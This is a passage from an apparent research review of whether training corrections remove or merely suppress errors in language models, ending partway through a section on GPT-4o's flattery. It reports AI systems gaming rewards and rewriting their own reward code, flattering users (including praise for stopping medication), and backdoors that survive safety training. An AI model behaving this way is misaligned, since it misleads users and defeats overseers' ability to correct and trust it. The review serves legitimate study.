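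Safety training on agent tasks can have a lasting effect. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and four models that had already had safety training. Further safety training on agent tasks made the models considerably safer, so the earlier training had evidently left room for improvement on such tasks. When the researchers then trained the models to be more helpful, 84% of the safety gain remained. They had expected safety to deteriorate dramatically, as it had in earlier work on chat.

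A problem can also return in a new setting. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), models that learned to use a search engine through reinforcement learning kept some of the caution from their earlier training, since they could turn harmful requests into harmless search queries, but they were less safe than the versions they started from. The remedy was to subtract from the reward a penalty based on how far each search query moved the model's internal state in a direction associated with harmful searches. Within 200 training steps, the models were as safe as they had been before search training, and they answered ordinary questions just as well. The negative feedback fixed the problem, but it acted directly on the searches in which the problem occurred.

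Denison and colleagues tested in 2024 whether correcting a fault also reduces a more serious form of it. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant ways of gaming the score, beginning with flattery. Occasionally the model went on to rewrite the code that calculated its own reward, which it had never been trained to do. Retraining it not to game the early tasks made this tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The correction therefore had some effect beyond flattery, but too little to rely on, since even rare tampering of this kind would be serious.

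### Good examples that reversed broad misbehaviour

The correction that spread most successfully involved no penalty. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied how training on one narrow kind of bad answer can make a model misbehave in general. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers, each set from a single field. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Training on insecure code had a similar effect.

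The researchers then continued training the model that had learned from insecure code, this time on harmless examples. After 200 examples, the misbehaviour no longer appeared on their 44 test prompts. The examples did not have to concern safety or ethics. Because this training used positive examples, the result doesn't show that labelling 200 bad answers as wrong would have worked as well.

The correction probably spread so far because the many kinds of bad answer had one cause. Wang and colleagues broke down the models' internal activity into separate features and found one that they interpret as a "toxic persona". It was active in all the misbehaving models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. If a single feature drives the errors, training that reduces its influence can fix errors that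 seem unrelated.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites two 2026 papers as showing that several methods can quickly reverse this kind of misbehaviour. But it may be unusually easy to correct, because the models had behaved well until shortly before and the harmless examples only had to restore that behaviour. An error from pre-training has no earlier good state to restore. The misbehaviour is also less common than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping earlier often prevented it. Good behaviour on 44 prompts also doesn't prove that the misbehaviour is gone, since planted behaviours can survive training that seems to have eliminated them.

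### Errors that the feedback rewards

In the cases so far, the feedback correctly identified the bad outputs, but sometimes the feedback itself causes the error. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training rewards the model for flattering users, and more of the same feedback will reinforce the habit.

By 2023, researchers had noticed that training models to follow instructions made them more likely to echo a user's opinions. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes a short round of fine-tuning on artificial examples that reduced this tendency. On questions with no right answer, the models repeated the user's view up to 10% less often, and the larger ones stopped endorsing sums that were obviously wrong. To use this approach, someone must first notice the habit and write examples against it.

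Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, propose a way to train models on feedback without teaching them its faults. They argue that random mistakes in feedback do limited harm, because training favours simple patterns and random mistakes don't form one. But "agree with the user" is a simple pattern, and the model will learn it if rewarded for it. Their method adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt, so that the model can attribute the pattern to that evaluator. When the model is used, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead.

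In one of two small experiments, Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The rewards simulated an evaluator who likes agreement to a degree *s*, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training:

| User's answer | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | *s* |
| Right | "Correct" | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger |
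| Right | "Incorrect" | 0 |

If the values of *s* are evenly spread, their average is 1, so a model that can't tell the evaluator's suggestibility gains as much on average by accepting a wrong sum as by rejecting it. When the prompt states the suggestibility, the model can learn to reject wrong sums for strict evaluators and accept them for suggestible ones. The researchers then tested the model with a suggestibility of 0%, which had never occurred in training.

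After training with descriptions, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions and 47.6% after training with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without descriptions. These figures are averages over nine training runs, and the method did not work reliably. The model learned to use the description in six runs but remained as sycophantic as the original model in the other three.

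In the second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles, each with a label such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". Before fine-tuning, the model was even-handed in 82.0% of cases. The same training without labels reduced this to 49.8%. The model trained with labels scored 64.8% when given the new label "unbiased", so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. A language model did the grading, and a related model had written the articles, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as only an indication.

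The method also depends on knowing how the evaluator errs. In these experiments the descriptions were accurate because the researchers had designed the evaluators. Developers often don't know their raters' biases, and the model would presumably still learn any bias that nobody described. The method also suppressed the error without removing it, since the model accepted more wrong sums when the prompt described a more suggestible evaluator.

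### Conditions for a correction to carry over

Varied training examples have the broadest support as a way to make a correction reach new cases. MacDiarmid and colleagues improved their feedback training by varying the prompts, and Alavi found something similar when training a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Training on 12 kinds of rewritten sentences raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7% on a test designed so that superficial cues fail. Choosing only the kinds that seemed most relevant did no better (62.3% to 62.8%). The examples should also include cases where the model's behavior should not change. Without them, BERT lost its ability to answer ordinary questions, and Mistral applied feedback to unrelated emails.

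The main evidence for using the model's own errors is the experiment by Wu and colleagues, which used small models and two artificial tasks. Real errors also help identify what to correct. Alavi's program examined a classifier's failures on a standard set of bird pictures and identified the background as the misleading cue. Training on ready-made images that differed only in background then raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.1% to 93.5%. Training on images from an automatic editor raised it to only 80.0%, largely because many of the edits did not really change the background.

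Whether training covered the deployment setting mattered in the studies of agents and in the experiment with eight cues. The 200 harmless examples that repaired GPT-4o are an exception, since they affected answers on topics they never mentioned. Both results make sense if training has to reach the cause of an error to correct it. A few examples may be enough when many errors share one cause, but each separate cause needs its own examples. Developers rarely know in advance whether errors share a cause, so testing in the deployment setting is safer.

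Few of these studies directly test the need for **an available correct alternative**, because most of them supplied the right answer. The best evidence comes from a version of the BERT experiment whose sentiment tests had no fixed answers and only required the model's answers to stay the same or shift in a given direction. The model satisfied the tests without learning to judge sentiment, and it called 95% of ordinary film reviews negative when only 47% were. However, penalties alone improved results on unseen code benchmarks, and a penalty made search models safe again, probably because those models already had good alternatives.

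Accurate feedback matters most when a correction is incomplete. In the bird photographs with two misleading cues, the background and a watermark, Alavi deliberately added training images in which the bird had changed but the label had not. When the training covered only the background, making 5% of the images wrong in this way lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%, because the network could fit the false labels by relying on the watermark. Training that covered both cues could include more of these images without the same loss of accuracy. Checking a small sample can catch wrong labels if they affect a whole category of examples. In a related test, an audit of 50 edited images of one kind found that all 50 were mislabeled, and discarding that kind raised accuracy on the worst group from 85.6% to 98.2%.

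## Evidence on whether a suppressed error is still in the model

After a correction, a model can answer correctly in every new case that developers think to test and still contain the error. Testing more outputs can't settle whether the error remains, because two models can give the same answers for different internal reasons.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) shows that a model can retain traces of an ability that no longer appears in its outputs. The researchers trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities in both languages, until the two barely differed. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model no longer knew Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, it learned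 the language much faster than the oracle. A new network with random weights, also trained to imitate the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The results were similar when the researchers tried to remove multiplication and division instead of Korean.

Researchers therefore need other kinds of evidence to tell suppression from removal. They can examine a model's weights and activations (the numbers its components produce while processing a text), or they can train the model further and see whether the error returns. Almost any model will learn Korean from enough Korean text, so the speed of relearning is informative only when compared with how quickly a model that never knew Korean learns it. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by giving the same extra training to a corrected model and to one retrained without the unwanted data. A model's written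 reasoning is a poor substitute for these methods because penalising what a model writes there can hide misconduct without reducing it.

### Toxic text after DPO

An early study of a corrected model's internals is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). They compared GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, before and after DPO had made it less toxic. Much of such a model's computation happens in layers whose output is a weighted sum:

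output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …, where *m*ᵢ = *f*(*k*ᵢ · *x*)

Here *x* is a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each component, or neuron, has a key *k*ᵢ, which determines how strongly it responds to *x*, and a value *v*ᵢ, which makes certain words more likely when the neuron is active.

To find the neurons that promote toxic text, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations. They picked the 128 neurons whose values pointed closest to the direction the classifier had learned. Several of these raised the probability of insults and swear words. Subtracting the value of one of them during generation lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

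DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic neurons' values. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in *x* that made the toxic neurons respond less. When the researchers made seven of these neurons respond more readily, the score rose to 0.458, about where it had started. Lee, Bai and colleagues report in the published version of the paper that DPO also bypassed Llama 2's toxic abilities without removing them.

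The small change in the weights proves little by itself, since fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly even when it teaches something new. The return of toxic text is better evidence, though the same intervention might also have made the original model more toxic.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. In four models that had not undergone DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO levels and changed nothing else.

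| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The toxic neurons account for only a minority of DPO's effect on toxicity, even in GPT-2, where their share is largest. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more. Changing only the neurons that contributed less reproduced most or all of DPO's effect in each model.

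This corrects the account of how DPO works, but it doesn't show that DPO removed anything, since the neurons' values again hardly changed. A correction spread thinly over a whole network is also harder to inspect, because researchers have no single part to examine to confirm that the error is gone.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already reached a similar view in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used models simple enough that they could control what each one learned. One model could count certain letters in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count only b's. In some of the training data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could answer by counting the a's and adding one.

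After this training, the model counted a's badly, but a simple classifier could often still predict the number of a's from its activations. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper", a small addition that changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying ability intact. In a related test, however, fine-tuning with a higher learning rate on data without the shortcut did change the underlying computation.

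That training taught a new task, but another of their experiments was closer to correcting a fault. They trained models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again, along with a control model that had not previously been trained on any. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the most effective of three fine-tuning methods, at two learning rates.

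| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained out, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained out, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Before the retraining, the three models wrote twists equally often, so this measure did not show that two of them still had the ability. The percentages are rough because each cell probably contains only about 16 stories, as all the values are close to multiples of one sixteenth. But the models' prediction errors on stories with twists showed the same pattern, falling within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached. The Korean experiment of 2025 supports the same conclusion, and its models' outputs matched much more closely.

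### Text learned from penalised examples

In those experiments, the model had the unwanted ability before anyone tried to correct it. A penalty can also introduce unwanted content. To make one string less likely than similar ones, a network has to store information that distinguishes that string, and it may later use this information to produce the string in another context.

Fabien Roger tested this in 2023 with random passwords of 16 tokens, each drawn from 26 possible tokens. He first trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, to write random passwords after the word "regular". He then used DPO to make 2,560 particular passwords less likely than random ones, showing the model each one 60 times as the rejected answer. Finally, he trained the model to write 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse", but never trained it to write the other 5%.

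If the model had learned nothing about those held-out passwords from the penalties, it would have given each of their tokens a probability of 1/26, or about 3.8%. After the word "reverse", it gave them an average of about 4.3% over eight runs, which is 13% higher. A whole 16-token password was therefore about seven times as likely (1.13¹⁶), although the chance of guessing one was still negligible.

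The effect was statistically significant, but it appeared only in some models, and only when Roger froze half of the network and held out less than a quarter of the passwords. The 13% was the peak during the last stage, not a stable result. Roger describes the setting as a worst case, and ordinary correction doesn't involve later rewarding a model for most of the outputs it was penalised for.

For most errors, the risk that a penalty will teach the model the error seems small, because the model already makes it, as when it writes "goed". The risk is greater when a penalised transcript contains content that the model would not otherwise have produced, such as details of a security flaw or private data.

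### Planted behaviours

Researchers can also deliberately hide a behaviour in a model by training it to act normally unless the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoors can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even adversarial training, and that adversarial training in some cases taught models to recognise their triggers better.

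The experiment is weak evidence about errors that feedback does reach. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, and the phrase never occurs in safety training, feedback has nothing to penalise, but a natural error like "goed" appears in responses to ordinary prompts. The experiment is more relevant to faults that occur only in certain settings, such as the misbehaviour in agent tasks that persisted after chat-style training.

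Later studies also removed many planted behaviours. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) added a harmless backdoor with a known trigger to models that already had an unknown one. Over 115 experiments, adding the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training the model to drop it removed nearly all the rest. In models with up to four backdoors, adding the harmless one erased only about 36%, but removing one known backdoor still eliminated 52 of the 60 others.

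*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses the same approach and attributes its effect to internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. If that is right, feedback on a known fault can also correct an unknown fault with the same cause. Other methods need more information. For example, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger, but in a real attack the defender often would not.

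### The return of unlearned knowledge

Much of the evidence on whether suppressed content returns comes from machine unlearning, which often uses the same penalties as other corrections. Several groups have found that harmless training can undo unlearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models to forget passages from the Harry Potter books. After fine-tuning on general information about the series, the models reproduced memorised text word for word. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) reported that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the performance models had before unlearning.

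Retraining a model on data related to what it unlearned might teach it the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024) ruled this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of different historical events. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. With every method they tried, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged its other knowledge. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so most of that information must still have been in the weights.

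Deeb and Roger also found signs that unlearning is more robust for facts learned in fine-tuning than for facts learned in pre-training. Many experiments use invented facts that researchers add by fine-tuning, so their results may overstate how well unlearning removes errors learned in pre-training.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of training bring unlearned content back. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found more recovery when the new data overlapped more with the unlearned data. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, pointing out that *BLUR*'s datasets with more overlap were often larger, so the models received more training on them. When they trained models for the same number of steps on each dataset, most of the difference disappeared. On the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much unlearned content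 as text about the books did.

Yoon and colleagues argue that similarity of form matters more. They took a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on facts about 200 fictitious authors, made it forget ten of those authors, and tested whether it would give their full names. Other facts about the same ten authors did little to restore the names, but questions of the same form about different authors ("What is the full name of the author born in …?") quickly brought them back.

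The penalties appear to have mainly affected the form of the answers. All the answers began in nearly the same way ("The full name of the author is …"), and unlearning suppressed this opening more than the name that followed. Training on other authors restored the opening, which appears to be why the model gave the name again.

Yoon and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in many ways before the unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, the names did not return. This also did less damage to facts the model was supposed to keep, with an average score of 0.31 on those facts, compared with 0.16 after unlearning on the original questions. Varied examples helped here, as they did in getting corrections to reach new cases. Similarity of form doesn't explain everything, though, because the filler text scored only 0.18 out of 1 on the paper's similarity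 measure, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. Presumably some content is so weakly suppressed that almost any further training can bring it back.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such recoveries. Unlearning may reduce how often the model gives answers that contain the forgotten knowledge, without changing those answers' probabilities relative to one another. Suppose that after unlearning, the model names an author in only one answer in a thousand, but the right name is still by far the most likely in those cases. Any training that makes the model name authors more often will then bring back the right name. The theory covers knowledge from fine-tuning but not from pre-training.

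For behaviour in general, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that further fine-tuning tends to return models to their pre-training behaviour, especially larger models and those with more pre-training data. They attribute this to pre-training using much more data than fine-tuning. Their theory also predicts that more thorough corrections revert faster, according to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). Models do not always revert, since safety training on agent tasks mostly survived later training for helpfulness.

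### Methods that resist relearning

Some newer penalties last longer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces JensUn. A model trained with it answered only 3% of the questions about forgotten facts after further fine-tuning, and no other method in the comparison withstood the fine-tuning. In a harder test, the figure rose to 15% after 1,000 steps. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) kept accuracy on forgotten material below 40% after five passes through similar data, while accuracy with most other methods rose to about 50%. Guessing would score 35%, so the advantage is modest.

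Lee, Foote and colleagues got stronger results by suppressing an ability with ordinary unlearning and then training a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model. The new network copies the old one's outputs but not its weights, so it has little opportunity to inherit an ability that the outputs don't reveal. In some tests it relearned the ability almost as slowly as a model that had never had it.

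Training a whole new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + αβ · random noise

The weights are unchanged when α is 0 and entirely random when α and β are both 1. Increasing α made the unlearning more durable, but the repair required more computation. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computation. The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model, where scores on a general knowledge test fell by about 5% and some other methods offered a similar trade-off.

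Developers can also plan for removal before training starts. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of a network for biology, let texts labelled as biology change only that part, and deleted that part after training. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model, compared with 13 million for a model treated with a standard unlearning method. General learning was about 6% slower. A similar technique for memorised text was less successful in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), where it made the model worse even before any deletion.

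*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest approach, leaving the unwanted material out, by filtering texts related to biological threats from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pre-training. They could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model may repeat something it never learned in training.

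The most durable of these methods rebuild the network or control what it learns in the first place, and none relies on negative feedback alone. But unlearning research usually tries to remove accurate knowledge, which later training on ordinary text may reinforce. Ordinary text usually supports a false claim less, so the claim may be less likely to return once the model has learned the right answer.

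### When suppression is enough

Suppressing an error is often enough if the error does little harm when it returns. If a model overuses a word and a correction cuts the rate to one answer in a thousand, the remaining cases hardly matter. But a model that gave a wrong drug dose at the same rate would produce 1,000 dangerous answers in every million.

How much this matters also depends on who controls the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can test for the error after each round of training and correct it again. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), nearly all of a model's unlearned knowledge returned within 200 steps of fine-tuning, but the researchers could restore the unlearning with little computation by reapplying the same change to the weights. Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't do this for other people's copies, so suppression is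 a weak safeguard against anyone who wants to recover the dangerous knowledge.

Suppression is not enough for some corrections. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns against treating removal and suppression as interchangeable ways to comply with the law. Blocking outputs may be enough to stop a model from reproducing a copyrighted text, but it doesn't remove the influence of someone's personal data from the weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, still considers suppression more pragmatic in general, because complete and irreversible removal is hard to guarantee.

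Suppression is least adequate for serious faults that appear only under unknown conditions, because developers can't monitor for a trigger they haven't identified. A low error rate in testing is weak evidence that a model is safe from such faults. Examining the model's internals, or training a copy further to see whether the fault returns, is worth the effort in these cases.

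## Errors corrected in deployed systems

Outsiders can't examine the weights of most commercial models or train a copy further to see whether an error comes back. They can only compare outputs before and after a release, which usually changes many things at once. When companies explain a correction, they normally report their own figures. The errors they explain also tend to be ones that users found funny or offensive, so the public record is skewed. The advantage of studying deployed systems is that millions of users test a correction on prompts that experimenters might not think of.

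### Goblin metaphors in ChatGPT

In late 2025, OpenAI's models developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1 that November. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

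The cause was a reward OpenAI had used to train the model for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose and that told the model to be playful with language. The reward was meant to favour answers in that style. When OpenAI's staff compared answers to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin", they found that the reward also favoured the creature words, which nobody had intended, in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

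The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality that had produced it. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, making goblins about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere. The remaining third of the mentions appeared in responses to users who had not chosen Nerdy. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI thinks the spread became worse because some of the model's own answers were reused as examples for later supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that contained goblins and gremlins.

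OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that had encouraged the model to use creature words, and filtered examples containing those words out of the training data. These measures addressed the cause of the habit without penalising the words themselves. Users and employees gave negative feedback in the form of complaints, but engineers used these to trace the problem, not to train the model directly.

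Only one measure targeted the words themselves, an instruction OpenAI added to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, because it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the question. Like other negative instructions, it works only while it is in the prompt, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it.

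The published results cover only part of the correction. Goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting, but that setting produced two thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would have lowered the total even if the model had not changed. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so the habit was in the model and not just in the prompt.

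A fair test of the other measures would need a model trained from the start without the reward and on filtered data, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for such a model. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, describes the goblins as a habit of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, which suggests they became less common in later models but isn't a measurement. Even a low rate in a later model would not show whether removing the reward or filtering the data had helped more. Filtering could also have side effects, because it discards whole examples over one word. OpenAI seems to have been aware of this, since it noted that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

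### Em dashes

By 2025 many readers took frequent em dashes as a sign that a chatbot had written a text. That November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions, which apply to all of a user's conversations. He gave no figures. The announced change was in how well the model followed an instruction, so it did not help users who had not given one.

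Larger changes in what models write by default came later. The best measurements are for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Two organisations compared it with its predecessor, Opus 5.

Researchers at Graphite, a marketing agency where Druck is chief AI officer, collected about 10,000 articles that people had published before ChatGPT existed. They gave each model only a summary of each article and asked it to write the article anew, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. Graphite added Opus 5.5 to the comparison on 1 October in an update to *AI Tells* (2026). All the models received the same prompt, and Franzen (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that it did not ask them to avoid familiar writing habits.

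The other was Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models. It analysed chat answers from August and September 2026, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported the results.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words, articles (Graphite) | 2.92 | 0.015 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words, chat answers (Arena) | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words, chat answers (Arena) | 6.10 | 1.64 |
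| Words per sentence, chat answers (Arena) | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer, chat answers (Arena) | 453 | 481 |
| Overused expressions, articles (Graphite) | 2,666 | 2,548 |
| Difference from human word use, articles (Graphite) | 0.064 | 0.052 |

Both sources show that the em dash nearly disappeared. Its use fell by 95% in chat answers and by more than 99% in articles, where Opus 5.5 uses about one in 67,000 words. The correction therefore worked on at least two different kinds of writing.

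In articles, however, Druck found that Opus 5 already used em dashes about as often as human writers. The correction therefore overshot, and Opus 5.5 now uses them about 1/200 as often as people do. The complaints may have been mostly about chat answers, in which Opus 5 used five times as many em dashes per word as in articles. Boggia's fine-tuning against "not X but Y" also overshot, as did OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose em-dash rate is 88% below the human rate.

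#### What took the dash's place

Arena's figures suggest that Opus 5.5 mostly replaces em dashes with full stops, which seems harmless. Its sentences are 17% shorter, and it also uses fewer semicolons.

The previous model, Opus 5, had made a less useful substitution. *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* reports, from one developer's log of coding sessions, that Opus 5 wrote double hyphens in code comments where earlier Claude models had written em dashes. In one session, the developer switched from Claude Fable to Opus 5 halfway through and changed nothing else. Fable had written 11 em dashes in comments, and the double hyphens began with Opus 5. The evidence is only one person's log, but the substitution resembles the invented case of "wented", because a count of em dashes would show an improvement while the punctuation habit continued. The substitution probably doesn't explain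 the drop in Graphite's articles, because Druck's description of the em dash includes the double hyphen.

Punto Informatico reports that Opus 5.5 avoids "it's not X, it's Y" but has started using "it's more than an X, it's a Y", which has almost the same structure. According to menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins "comme une IA"*, Arena also found a sharp rise in hedging words such as "perhaps" and "probably".

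#### Thousands of overused expressions

The number of overused expressions fell modestly, from 2,666 to 2,548, but this does not establish that other habits grew to replace the em dash. Graphite counts a word, phrase or sentence pattern if the model uses it at least twice as often as human writers and often enough to measure. By that definition, the em dash was not among Opus 5's overused expressions to begin with, so eliminating it could not have lowered the total. The total also doesn't measure how strongly a model overuses each expression, so it would stay the same if a phrase fell from 50 times the human rate to three times.

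Graphite's measure of overall word use, which does take size into account, moved 19% closer to human writing. Its score for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of plain statement, also moved closer, falling from 16.75 to 10.57 against a human average of 6.65. The mannered prose scores are a model's judgments of style, made by Claude Opus 5 without being told who had written each text.

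Some expressions did become more common. Opus 5.5 writes "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often, while "is genuinely" was 26 times as common in Opus 5 as in Opus 5.5. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Opus 5.5 uses "this matters" 116 times as often as human writers. These expressions more likely come from other changes in training than from avoiding dashes, since none seems able to replace a dash and each version of a model has its own habits. For example, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol share only 45% of the overused expressions that Druck found in the two models. *The Economist*'s separate study of 1.2 million words, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *How to spot AI writing*, similarly found that the words chatbots overuse had changed with software updates and no longer included "delve".

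This evidence does not show how Anthropic reduced the dashes, and the training method is not public. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports the company's statement that the model is easier to understand and follows writing instructions more closely. Druck suspects that developers test for well-known habits and try to remove them, but calls this a guess. Anthropic could have produced the same numbers by penalising the dash, filtering it out of the training examples or rewarding plain writing in general.

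Graphite's business is also a reason for some caution. Clubic reports that a *Gizmodo* writer pointed out that the study comes from a marketing agency and compared such fixes to whack-a-mole. However, Graphite has published its articles and data, so others can check the counts, and Arena's separate analysis is consistent with the em dash finding.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. People posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user on stopping their medication.

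Users' feedback had probably contributed to the flattery. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considered this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update as a whole had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so it is unclear how much the buttons contributed.

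*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, that support the idea that ratings reward flattery. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more, so users who are told they were right have little reason to press thumbs-down.

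OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model, which took about a day. A rollback is the most reliable way to remove an error that an update has just introduced, because it replaces the weights. However, it teaches the model nothing, discards whatever the update had improved, and can't fix an error that existed before the update.

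OpenAI did not publish how often the model flattered users before, during and after the update. The tests it used to decide on a release did not include one for flattery. Results from its standard tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

#### A direct penalty in GPT-5

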